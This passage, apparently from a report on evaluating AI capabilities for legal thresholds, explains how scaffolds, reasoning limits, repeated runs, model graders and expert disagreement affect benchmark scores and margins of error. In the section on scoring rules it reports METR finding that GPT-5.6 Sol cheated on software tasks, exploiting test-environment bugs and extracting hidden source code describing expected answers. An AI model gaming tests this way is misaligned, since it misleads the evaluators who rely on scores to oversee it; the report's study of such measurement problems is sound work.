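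Safety filters can also make runs fail. Anthropic's filters stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs on Accelerate Bench because they misclassified ordinary optimisation work as cybersecurity or biology. Liu and colleagues scored these runs as zero, which gave the model 59.4%. On the other 29 tasks it scored 65.6%. A test on cyberattacks or pathogens would set off the filters far more often. Its score would then measure the filtered service rather than the model itself, and would be a poor guide to what someone could do after getting around the filters.

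A fault in the service used to reach a model can look like a lack of ability. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 32 sessions of Java programming, and the model Kimi K2.6 came last with 28 points out of 100. The transcripts showed that OpenRouter, the service used to reach the model, was garbling its tool calls. The model also kept repeating the garbled calls after error messages, so the service's fault does not fully explain the low score.

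In the same test, GLM-5.1 averaged 67.3 points on the researchers' own computers and scored 60.6 in a single run through OpenRouter. The gap is about seven times the standard deviation between runs, and Podivilov and colleagues do not explain it.

### Limits on time, steps and reasoning

Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in nano-agent, which allowed 500 tool calls per task, and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, which allowed only 100. Bjarnason and colleagues did not test the scaffold and the call limit separately, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the scaffold. At temperature 0, five attempts in R2E-Gym brought the model's score to about 60%, close to its single-attempt score in nano-agent. The model could therefore solve many of the tasks in R2E-Gym, but not reliably.

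How much an agent can do within a time limit also depends on the speed of the provider's servers. Podivilov and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored slightly higher than the more careful V4 Pro, partly because it produced text more than twice as fast and so did more in the time allowed. Anthropic's engineers have the impression that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because servers respond more slowly when busy, though they have not measured this. A limit on tokens or steps avoids the problem.

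Limiting how much a model may reason can change its score substantially. Aggarwal and colleagues ran agents on 50 tasks from OSWorld, in which the agent operates a desktop computer using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 33.6% at low reasoning effort and 57.6% at medium. The low setting even took longer, because the model kept repeating actions that didn't work.

Evaluators can check any such limit by raising it and seeing whether the score keeps rising. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on OSWorld at both low and medium effort, so more reasoning did not help on that test. On a harder successor test, it scored 35.3% at low effort, 59.9% at medium and 60.2% at high. Testing only at low effort would have understated its ability by about 25 points.

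These are office tasks, so they don't show where the score would level off in a test of, say, network intrusion. The evaluator has to repeat the check on the dangerous task itself. If the score is still rising at the highest limit tested, that score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The Code of Practice's minimum for elicitation effort is a reason to set generous limits when the threat is a well-funded group with weeks to spend, since a limit chosen to keep the test affordable reveals little about what such a group could do with the model.

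### One model in two scaffolds

The largest recent scaffold effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and goals by playing (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The non-profit ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds in September 2026 and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

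| Scaffold | What the model keeps between steps | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, plus a condensed record of long conversations | 99.9% | $19,000 |

The scaffold had more effect than the amount of reasoning. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than in the Standard scaffold at maximum effort.

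TNW reports that the widely shared comparison was Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold, where Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI had already run Sol with retained reasoning and condensed conversations in July and got 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is nearly five times 7.8%, yet the title of OpenAI's own post, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), claims only a tripling, so 38.3% and 7.8% may not be strictly comparable.

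Switching scaffolds can also help one model and harm another. In Podivilov and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 63.6 in Anthropic's scaffold Claude Code and 58.2 in a scaffold made by the researchers' own company. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.2 in Claude Code and 81.5 in the company's scaffold. Aggarwal and colleagues found that the better scaffold for a single model can change with its reasoning effort. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 75.6% in OpenAI's scaffold Codex and 61.8% in a simpler one, but at medium effort it scored 67.6% in Codex and 75.6% in the simpler one. Part of that reversal may be chance, because the test used only 50 tasks and apparently one run per setting.

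### Which of the two scores a legal threshold would mean

No law applies to every model that scores above 80% on ARC-AGI-3, but if one did, GPT-6 Astra would be above the threshold with one scaffold and below it with the other.

If the law is about what people can do with a model, 99.9% is the better figure. The Code of Practice's rules on elicitation also support using it.

Commenting on Sol's results, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted general settings that are open to all of a provider's customers, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost. He ruled out scaffolds made specially to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. This makes sense for a benchmark of general reasoning, but a regulator worried about cyberattacks should be less strict, since attackers do build special software for breaking into networks. The regulator should exclude only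 scaffolds that exploit the test itself, for instance by containing its answers.

The argument for 62.7% is that a threshold is meaningful only for the scaffold its drafters had in mind. If they chose 80% after looking at Standard scaffold scores, applying it to Provider Adapter scores would make the law stricter than they intended. A fixed scaffold also keeps scores comparable from year to year.

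Scores from a fixed scaffold fall further behind what users can achieve as better scaffolds appear. If the law instead requires the best available scaffold, a model's score can rise after release even though nobody has changed the model, and it may cross the threshold months later. Such a law has to specify who retests the model and when.

The choice of scaffold matters just as much when the rule compares two models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with one scaffold and 38.3% with another. If Opus 5 were the reference model and this were one of the benchmarks, whether Sol met the benchmark condition would depend on the scaffold. Testing both models in the same scaffold doesn't solve this, because it may suit one of them better. It is fairer to choose the best of several scaffolds for each model, using separate tasks to make the choice, as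 with prompts.

### Where repeated runs agree

Some agents score almost the same on every run. In Aggarwal and colleagues' five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 OSWorld tasks, at low reasoning effort, Astra averaged 90.8% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Four runs scored 91.6% and one scored 87.6%. Astra got the same mark every time on 48 of the tasks and failed the other two once each, in the same run. Retrying hardly helped, as Astra fully solved 87.2% of tasks on average in one attempt and 88.0% at least once in five.

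This fits the formula from the previous section, in which tasks that an agent always or never solves add nothing to the run-to-run error. The test is nearly too easy for Astra, so few tasks have an uncertain outcome. On the 32 harder tasks of Accelerate Bench, Astra's score had a standard deviation of 2.5 points over three runs.

| Test | Agent | Tasks | Runs | Standard deviation, in points | Largest possible with independent tasks |
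|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 500 | 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| OSWorld, selected tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 5 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| Accelerate Bench | GPT-6 Astra | 32 | 3 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Accelerate Bench | Hy4-Preview (Tencent) | 32 | 3 | 4.4 | 8.8 |

These standard deviations are imprecise because each comes from only three to ten runs. The last column shows that run-to-run error depends heavily on the number of tasks. A test of 32 tasks can have four times the error of a test of 500, and tests of long tasks are usually small because each task is expensive to build and run.

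A combined score can hide unstable results. When Podivilov and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 five times, its score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points on a scale of 0 to 100. That score is an average of six measures. Five are ratings by another model, and the sixth, a set of pass/fail checks, accounted for 60.5% of the variance.

They attribute this to "a small set of unstable points", but in 16 of the 32 sessions the agent passed the checks on some runs and failed them on others. From their counts, the pass rate alone would have a run-to-run standard error of about six points. A legal threshold would more likely apply to a pass rate than to a score that combines it with ratings for pleasantness.

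Repeating agent tests is expensive. Based on the cost of ARC Prize's runs, ten runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 would cost between $190,000 and $260,000. Aggarwal and colleagues save money by using only 50 of 295 OSWorld tasks, which cuts the running time by about 85%. They chose tasks that rank agents in nearly the same order as the full set. But an agent's score on the 50 tasks differed from its full score by 2.2 points on average, and with 49 or 51 tasks the difference was more than four points, so the 2.2-point figure is probably partly luck. Such a subset is adequate for ranking agents, but the omitted tasks could put an agent near a threshold on the wrong side of it, however many times the evaluator repeats the rest.

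## Checking the grader

A grader can mark answers incorrectly, and rerunning the test usually repeats the mistake. Evaluators use four kinds of grader, which fail in different ways.

| Grader | Does it repeat its own mark? | Typical constant error | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Always | Rejects right answers in an unexpected form | Read a sample of the rejected answers |
| Test program | Almost always | Rejects correct solutions or accepts incomplete ones | Have engineers review the tests |
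| Human expert | Not reliably | Personal strictness, or a personal idea of a good answer | Have a second expert mark the same answers |
| Model | Mostly | Strictness that depends on the model and its version | Compare its marks with an expert's |

Fixed rules mainly fail by rejecting correct answers because of their formatting, which is easy to see once someone reads the rejected replies. Errors in the other three grading methods take more work to find.

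### Test programs that reject correct solutions

SWE-Bench Pro is a set of programming tasks in which an agent adds a feature to a real software project and automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which it had found to be flawed, and then audited the replacement too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Investigator agents reviewed these, a researcher made the final decision, and 200 were judged to be broken. Experienced engineers, five to each task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

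Some tests fail correct solutions because they require details that the task description never mentioned, and others check so little that incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named insufficient checking as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1%.

The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some of those passes may be deserved, because a model can satisfy an unreasonably strict test by luck, but the score is no longer the share of tasks the model did correctly.

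### The scoring rule is part of the grader

Even when nobody disputes what a model did, the score depends on what the evaluator counts as a success. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

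| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as failure makes the model look weaker than it is if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model for finding an answer that would not exist in a real project, although finding it takes skills that matter for cyberattacks. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

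METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A law with a 40-hour threshold could not have been applied so flexibly. It would have to state in advance how to count cheating, because Sol would have been below the threshold under METR's standard rule and above it under the other two.

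### How a rubric becomes a mark

Evaluators increasingly use a model to grade open-ended answers. For example, if a chemistry question asks for a plan to purify a salt, the rubric might give three points for dissolving it in a little hot water and two for letting the solution cool slowly. Software sends the grading model a prompt with the question, the answer, one criterion or the whole rubric, and an instruction to reply with a fixed label such as "met" or "not met". The grading model writes its reply token by token, like any other model. The software then finds the label in the reply, adds up the points and divides by the maximum.

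A model grader is open to the same problems as the model under test, including random variation in sampling, sensitivity to the prompt and changes made by the provider.

The choice of labels also affects how well a model grader agrees with people. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), three model graders agreed with people much better when they could only choose between "met" and "not met" (0.72 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they could also give partial credit (0.53 to 0.57). Part of that drop is unavoidable, because three labels are harder to match than two. For numerical marks, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the best agreement with people on a scale from 0 to 5.

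### Three measures of agreement

Evaluators check how well a model grader works by having an expert mark some of the same answers. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of how well agents analyse biological images, the expert and the model grader each reached a decision on the same 922 rubric criteria.

| | Expert: pass | Expert: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 623 | 68 | 691 |
| Grader: fail | 48 | 183 | 231 |
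| Total | 671 | 251 | 922 |

They agreed on 806 criteria, or 87.4%. But two people who handed out passes and fails at random would also agree often if both gave mostly passes. With the totals in the table, they would agree on 0.728 × 0.749 + 0.272 × 0.251, or 61.4% of the criteria. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the two graders covered:

kappa = (0.874 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614) = 0.67.

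A kappa of 0 means the graders agree as often as expected by chance, 1 means they always agree, and a negative value means they agree less often than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when failures are rare. On the criteria that *BIABench* classed as critical, the grader and the expert agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.52. The expert marked just 8 of the 221 criteria as failed, and the grader marked four of those 8 as failed too. A grader that passed everything would have agreed with the expert 96% of the time and had a kappa of 0.

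Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders who mark the same answers. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of graders, even when some marks are missing. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can treat a 3 against a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

For numerical marks, the intraclass correlation measures the share of variation that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the graders. The absolute-agreement version is lower when one grader always gives one point less than another. Ordinary correlation ignores that difference, so two graders can correlate perfectly and still put a model on opposite sides of a threshold.

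*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on testing agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.80 for scores that decide compliance with a rule and 0.67 for exploratory work. These thresholds are one researcher's suggestions, but he is right that the common labels, such as "substantial" for a kappa above 0.61, come from behavioural science and have no special authority here.

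### Whether a model grader repeats its mark

Most model graders are fairly consistent when they mark the same answers repeatedly under the same conditions. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini mark 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but about as large as the gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

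Rewording a grader's instructions reduces its reliability more. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 model graders 880 items, each paired with two instructions that mean the same thing, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated each instruction unchanged so they could subtract the grader's ordinary inconsistency.

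| Task | Agreement lost to rewording, in points |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
| Choosing the reply that people preferred | 4.5 |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

These averages leave out graders that gave the same mark less than 90% of the time when an instruction was repeated. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same coherence rating 91.6% of the time when the instruction was repeated and 73.6% when it was reworded. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 100% and 66.8%, so a grader can be fully consistent across reruns and still be very sensitive to wording. Rewording reduces agreement most for ratings, which depend most on judgement. No independent reviewer checked that each pair of instructions asks for exactly the same thing, so some of the lost agreement could come from real differences in meaning.

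The rubric's text also influences marks. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers could predict a grader's verdicts better than chance from the rubric alone. This is a reason to test several wordings, though the result could mean only that some criteria are harder to meet than others.

Position bias, the preference for whichever answer comes first, can make a grader look better than it is. An earlier version of *JudgeSense* always put the correct answer first, so a grader that always replied "A" looked perfect. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version. The new one presents every pair in both orders, so the same grader scores only 50%. Stanford AIMS Lab also recommends swapping the order, because a grader with this bias will change its verdict when the order changes.

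### Why averaging doesn't remove bias

A mark is the correct mark plus the grader's bias plus a chance error. If the same grader marks an answer K times and the evaluator takes the average,

expected squared error = bias² + (variance of the chance error) / K.

More repeats reduce random error but not a grader's systematic bias, which can be large. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) preregistered hypotheses and had 12 models mark 977 student practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. All 12 models' marks had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation alone would not have revealed this difference.

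Repeated marks from one model had a standard deviation of about 43 points. With ten repeats, the random error in Sonnet 4.6's average would fall to about 14 points, but the average would still be 189 points too low.

Combining different models removes only the part of the bias that they don't share. Eleven of the 12 models were harsher than the human markers, so the average of all 12 is still 88 points too low. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) found a similar limit when three models judged the safety of replies to people with psychosis. Their majority vote agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.74, no better than the best single model (0.75).

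Bias also changes when the provider updates the grader. Moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the essay marks by 133 points, and moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. If a company marks its reference model's answers with one version and its new model's answers with the next, the update alone could shift the result of the Code of Practice comparison in either direction. The company should use the same version for both sets.

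A detailed rubric seems to reduce these differences greatly. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the choice of grading model accounted for only 0.2% of the variance in exam scores, compared with 16.7% in Sunkavalli's study. Exam questions have official answers, while essays call for an overall impression, so both results can be right. Without the rubric, the exam scores rose and the graders disagreed more.

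*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) also supports rubrics. When two models rated the severity of errors in clinical notes without a rubric, their agreement (kappa) was 0.18. Another pair reached 0.66 with a detailed rubric. Because the models also differed, the rubric may not explain all of the improvement.

### Correcting bias with a human-marked sample

In the *BIABench* table, the grader passed 74.9% of the criteria and the expert passed 72.8%. The bias looks small because the grader's mistakes partly cancelled each other out. It passed 27% of the criteria the expert failed and failed 7% of those the expert passed.

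With the same error rates, a model that should score 40% would get 0.40 × 0.93 + 0.60 × 0.27, or 53.4%, and one that should score 90% would get about 86%. The grader therefore shrinks every difference between models by about a third, so a true gap of ten points looks like less than seven. Under the Code's comparison rule, that makes a more capable new model look closer to the reference model than it is.

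*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula that reverses the effect:

corrected score = (observed score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, here 0.93, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails, here 0.73. For the weaker model, the result is (0.534 + 0.73 − 1) / (0.93 + 0.73 − 1), or 0.40.

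A simpler method, prediction-powered inference, subtracts the grader's average error on a sample that an expert has also marked. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives its variance, which amounts to

variance = p(1 − p) / n + (variance of the grader's errors) / m,

where the grader alone marks n answers and passes a share p of them, and the expert also marks a separate m.

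Suppose a grader with *BIABench*'s error rates marks 1,000 answers and an expert marks another 100. The grader's score has a standard error of only 1.4 points, but it is biased. The corrected score has a standard error of 3.8 points, compared with 4.5 points using the expert's 100 marks alone, so the precision depends mostly on the expert's marks. A grader that erred on 5% of answers would reduce the corrected score's standard error to about 2.6 points.

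*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 expert-marked answers, because the correction can work badly with very few. In this example, 15 would give a standard error of about nine points, too large for most thresholds. The marked answers also have to be drawn at random from those of the model under test, because the grader may miss another model's mistakes more often.

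Subtracting one average error doesn't fix bias that varies with the quality of the answer. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 for the essays and used Nova Lite, one of the harshest graders. Before any correction, 56% of all the essays wrongly failed and 1% wrongly passed. After he corrected the scores using 100 human-marked essays, 10% wrongly failed and 16% wrongly passed. The overall pass rate went from 55 points too low to about six points too high.

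### When the experts disagree

All of these corrections treat the expert's mark as the right one. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. After a 90-minute joint practice session, three certified psychiatrists used eight five-point scales with detailed descriptions to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. The pooled intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.27, so only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the answers. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised it to 0.53. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicide.

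Much of the disagreement came from consistent differences between the psychiatrists. On the scale for whether an answer made the AI's limits clear, one gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while another gave mostly 3s, 4s and 5s. Interviews showed that the stricter one gave high marks only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. If the passing score were 3, at most 8% of the answers would have passed with the first psychiatrist and nearly all with the second.

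Neither standard is unreasonable, but averaging them gives a mark that neither psychiatrist would defend. For a legal test, someone has to choose the standard and write it into the rubric. The criterion "the answer states that it comes from an AI" leaves much less to the expert's judgment than "the answer sets appropriate boundaries".

A model's average score can be reliable even when graders' agreement on single answers is low. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two experts marked how well models predicted the results of experiments. Their marks had a correlation of 0.65 for single answers but 0.94 for the averages of ten models. Averaging over many answers cancels random disagreements but not a constant difference in strictness, which a correlation would not show.

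### Biology and cyber rubrics

Capability thresholds matter most in biology and cybersecurity, but comparable figures for these fields are scarce. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* reports that a model grader matched human experts in preliminary checks on dangerous biology, and that a more rigorous study is needed.

Research in neighbouring fields suggests that biologists don't always agree. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts assessing papers on whether microbes cause cancer usually gave the same answers to multiple-choice questions but disagreed completely on 20% of the ratings. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated AI analyses of lung cancer data with an intraclass correlation of −0.15. That sample was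 small and the analyses were similar in quality, which pushes the coefficient down.

There is more evidence for cybersecurity, and most of it is better:

- In *SecRespond* (2026), a test of responding to break-ins, one expert and the model graders had a weighted kappa (which counts near misses as partial agreement) of 0.94 on 60 checkpoints.
- In *PentestEval* (2025), three professionals independently worked out reference solutions for simulated attacks, and every alpha was above 0.85.
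- In *PentestJudge* (2025), the model Kimi K2 agreed with human graders on 79% of the rubric's requirements, without a correction for chance.
- In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), two of the researchers marked models' answers to questions about software security, with kappas of only 0.41 and 0.42.

Only the last of these, like the psychiatrist study, measures agreement between people who independently marked the same AI answers, and it has the lowest agreement. *SecRespond* used a single expert, so it can't show whether a second would have agreed. An evaluator whose rubric will inform a legal decision should therefore have at least two experts separately mark the same sample of answers before relying on either to correct a model grader.

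## Combining the sources of variation into one margin of error

A score varies with the choice of questions, prompts, runs, scaffolds and graders, so a margin of error based on only one of these is too small. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in a 1972 book, is a way to measure them together. The evaluator varies several conditions in one experiment, works out how much variation each one causes, and adds up the results.

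### The crossed design and its formula

In a crossed design, the model answers every question under every prompt several times. For the chemistry test, 200 questions, ten prompts and five runs of each prompt make 10,000 answers. Every prompt gets the same questions, so no prompt can look better just because it got easier ones.

The marks vary for four reasons, each with its own variance. The values in the table are for an invented model that scores about 60%.

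| Variance | Why marks differ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A (items) | The model finds some questions easier than others | 0.14 |
| B (prompts) | Some prompts give a higher average score than others | 0.0009 |
| C (item by prompt) | A prompt helps on some questions and hurts on others | 0.03 |
| E (runs) | The same question under the same prompt gets a different answer next time | 0.07 |

For n items, P prompts and R runs of each prompt,

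variance of the mean = A/n + B/P + C/(nP) + E/(nPR),

and the standard error is the square root of the total. Each variance shrinks with the number of separate draws behind it. All 10,000 answers bring fresh run-to-run chance, so the model's inconsistency almost disappears from the average. But a prompt that costs the model three points costs it three points across the whole test, so ten prompts are only ten draws, however many questions they cover.

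With one prompt and one run, the last term is the run-to-run formula for question-and-answer tests. Adding the terms is valid only if the effects are independent.

### What 10,000 answers buy

The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for four ways of testing the invented model. A/n stays in the calculation if the 200 questions represent a wider field, but drops out if the evaluator cares only about these questions, because the items are then fixed.

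| Design | Answers needed | These 200 questions only | Questions like these |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one run | 200 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| One prompt, 50 runs | 10,000 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Ten prompts, one run each | 2,000 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Ten prompts, five runs each | 10,000 | 1.1 | 2.8 |

Running one prompt 50 times takes as much compute as running ten prompts five times each, but gives a standard error three times as large when the items are fixed. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the extra prompts, and running each of the ten prompts once would be almost as good.

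Repeating the test with the same wording would not reveal any of this, because both runs would carry the same error from the prompt. Each score's standard error from rerunning is only √(0.07/200), or 1.9 points, so two such runs will usually agree within about five points.

The binomial formula, which uses only the average score and the number of questions, gives a standard error of 3.5 points for one run. It covers A, C and E, which add up to 0.24, but leaves out B. This omission matters more on a larger test. With 2,000 questions and one prompt, the binomial standard error falls to 1.1 points, while the true standard error is still 3.2. An interval labeled 95% would then contain the true score only about half the time.

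Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, observed the same effect in real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. He had models do the judging. With one grader and one prompt, the 95% interval missed the average over all his graders and prompts more often as the data grew. At 2,000 comparisons, it contained that average only 78% of the time.

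Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get rid of E, because doing so can increase A. He imagines a true/false test on which the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. At the normal temperature, A is 1/12 and E is 1/6, and repeated runs can average E away. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so E is zero but A is 1/4, three times as large. Only more questions can reduce A's effect on the margin of error.

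### Estimating the four variances

The evaluator can work out all four variances from the table of 10,000 marks. The averages in that table vary partly because of true differences and partly because of leftover noise, so each step after the first subtracts the noise:

1. For each question under each prompt, take the variance of the five marks, then average over all 2,000 combinations. This is E, here 0.07.
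2. Average the five marks in each combination. Subtract the question's overall average and the prompt's overall average, and add back the grand average. Square what is left, add up the squares and divide by 199 × 9. The result, 0.044, is C + E/5, so C is 0.03.
3. Take the variance of the ten prompts' scores. The result, 0.00112, is B + C/200 + E/1,000, so B is 0.0009.
4. Take the variance of the 200 questions' averages. The result, 0.1444, is A + C/10 + E/50, so A is 0.14.

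An evaluator who treats the items as fixed can get the 1.1 points directly by dividing the standard deviation of the ten prompt scores (√0.00112, or 3.3 points) by √10.

Tables of real results often have gaps because some runs fail or cost too much. Messing estimates the variances with restricted maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method that works with unequal numbers of runs. NIST recommends a related model of the odds of a right answer, which suits answers scored 0 or 1. This model can give narrower intervals but requires more assumptions about the questions.

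With only one run per prompt, an evaluator cannot tell C from E. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes this for tests that a model grades. The margin of error is still correct for that design, but the evaluator cannot predict how much additional runs would narrow it.

B is the hardest of the four to estimate because it rests on so few prompts. If ten prompt scores have a standard deviation of 3.3 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 2.3 to 6.1. To allow for this, the evaluator should calculate the 95% interval by multiplying the standard error by 2.26 instead of 1.96, which widens the interval from about ±2.1 to ±2.4 points. With three prompts, the multiplier would be 4.3.

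The prompts also have to measure the same thing, so Messing requires that they share the task, the answer format and the amount of reasoning allowed. In his test on MMLU, four prompts gave scores between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before the answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. He excluded that prompt, which is right for a capability test, but an evaluator could abuse the same rule to discard prompts that give inconvenient scores. The evaluator should therefore set the requirements before seeing any results.

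### Adding graders and scaffolds

If a model or a person does the grading, the formula gains two terms. With G graders, each marking every answer, they are

(grader variance)/G + (item-by-grader variance)/(nG).

Grader variance measures how much graders differ in overall strictness. Suppose it is 0.0016, a standard deviation of four points. With one grader, the standard error of the chemistry score rises from 1.1 points to 4.1, even with ten prompts, five runs and fixed items. Using four graders would reduce it to 2.3, but adding questions would not reduce the error from grader strictness. These figures leave out the smaller item-by-grader term.

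How much each source matters varies greatly between tests. AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, the non-profit that paid Messing's salary for this work. On that benchmark, the choice among three grading models accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, the models' disagreement over particular items for another 16.7%, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, which needs no model grader, differences between questions accounted for about 80%.

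A small pilot can show where to spend the budget. For the safety benchmark, Messing calculated that using three prompts and three graders instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three graders and eight repeats would cut it only 5% further, at 120 times the original cost.

Scaffolds likewise add one term for how much they raise or lower all scores and another for how they interact with items. Whether this variation counts as error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 30,000 attempts by 54 models on nine agent benchmarks. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models themselves, whatever the scaffold.

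Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the models' reliability by at most 0.10. On a web-browsing test, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. These figures are rough because six of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also found that the scores were less reliable than the rankings, which is a problem for any fixed threshold.

The method above suits a rule about typical performance. When two scaffolds give scores as far apart as GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% and 99.9%, the average describes neither scaffold's performance. A rule about the best attainable performance calls for a different calculation. For the chemistry model, five runs of the best prompt on 200 questions not used to choose it would have a standard error of √((A + C)/200 + E/1,000), or about 3.0 points. The formula does not include the gap between the best prompt the evaluator found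 and the best one that somebody else might find.

### When the items count as fixed

Treating the items as fixed cuts the chemistry model's standard error from 2.8 points to 1.1, so evaluators have a motive to do it. It is justified when the question is about those particular items, for example, when a rule attaches a duty to the score on a named test, or when the items cover the whole subject, such as every step of one laboratory procedure. An engineer checking whether a software update changed a score can also treat the items as fixed.

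Laws and safety policies mostly concern capabilities, so a benchmark's items are a sample of possible questions and the margin of error should include A/n. NIST found that a difference between two models can be statistically significant for the questions in a benchmark but not for the wider set of similar questions.

Many published intervals nevertheless hold the items fixed, and this is not obvious to readers. Messing lists several benchmarks whose error bars reflect only repeated runs on the same tasks. OpenAI calculates intervals this way in its system cards, and acknowledges that doing so "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranks models on 89 tasks, and its published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing included the choice of tasks and the interaction between models and scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all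 16.

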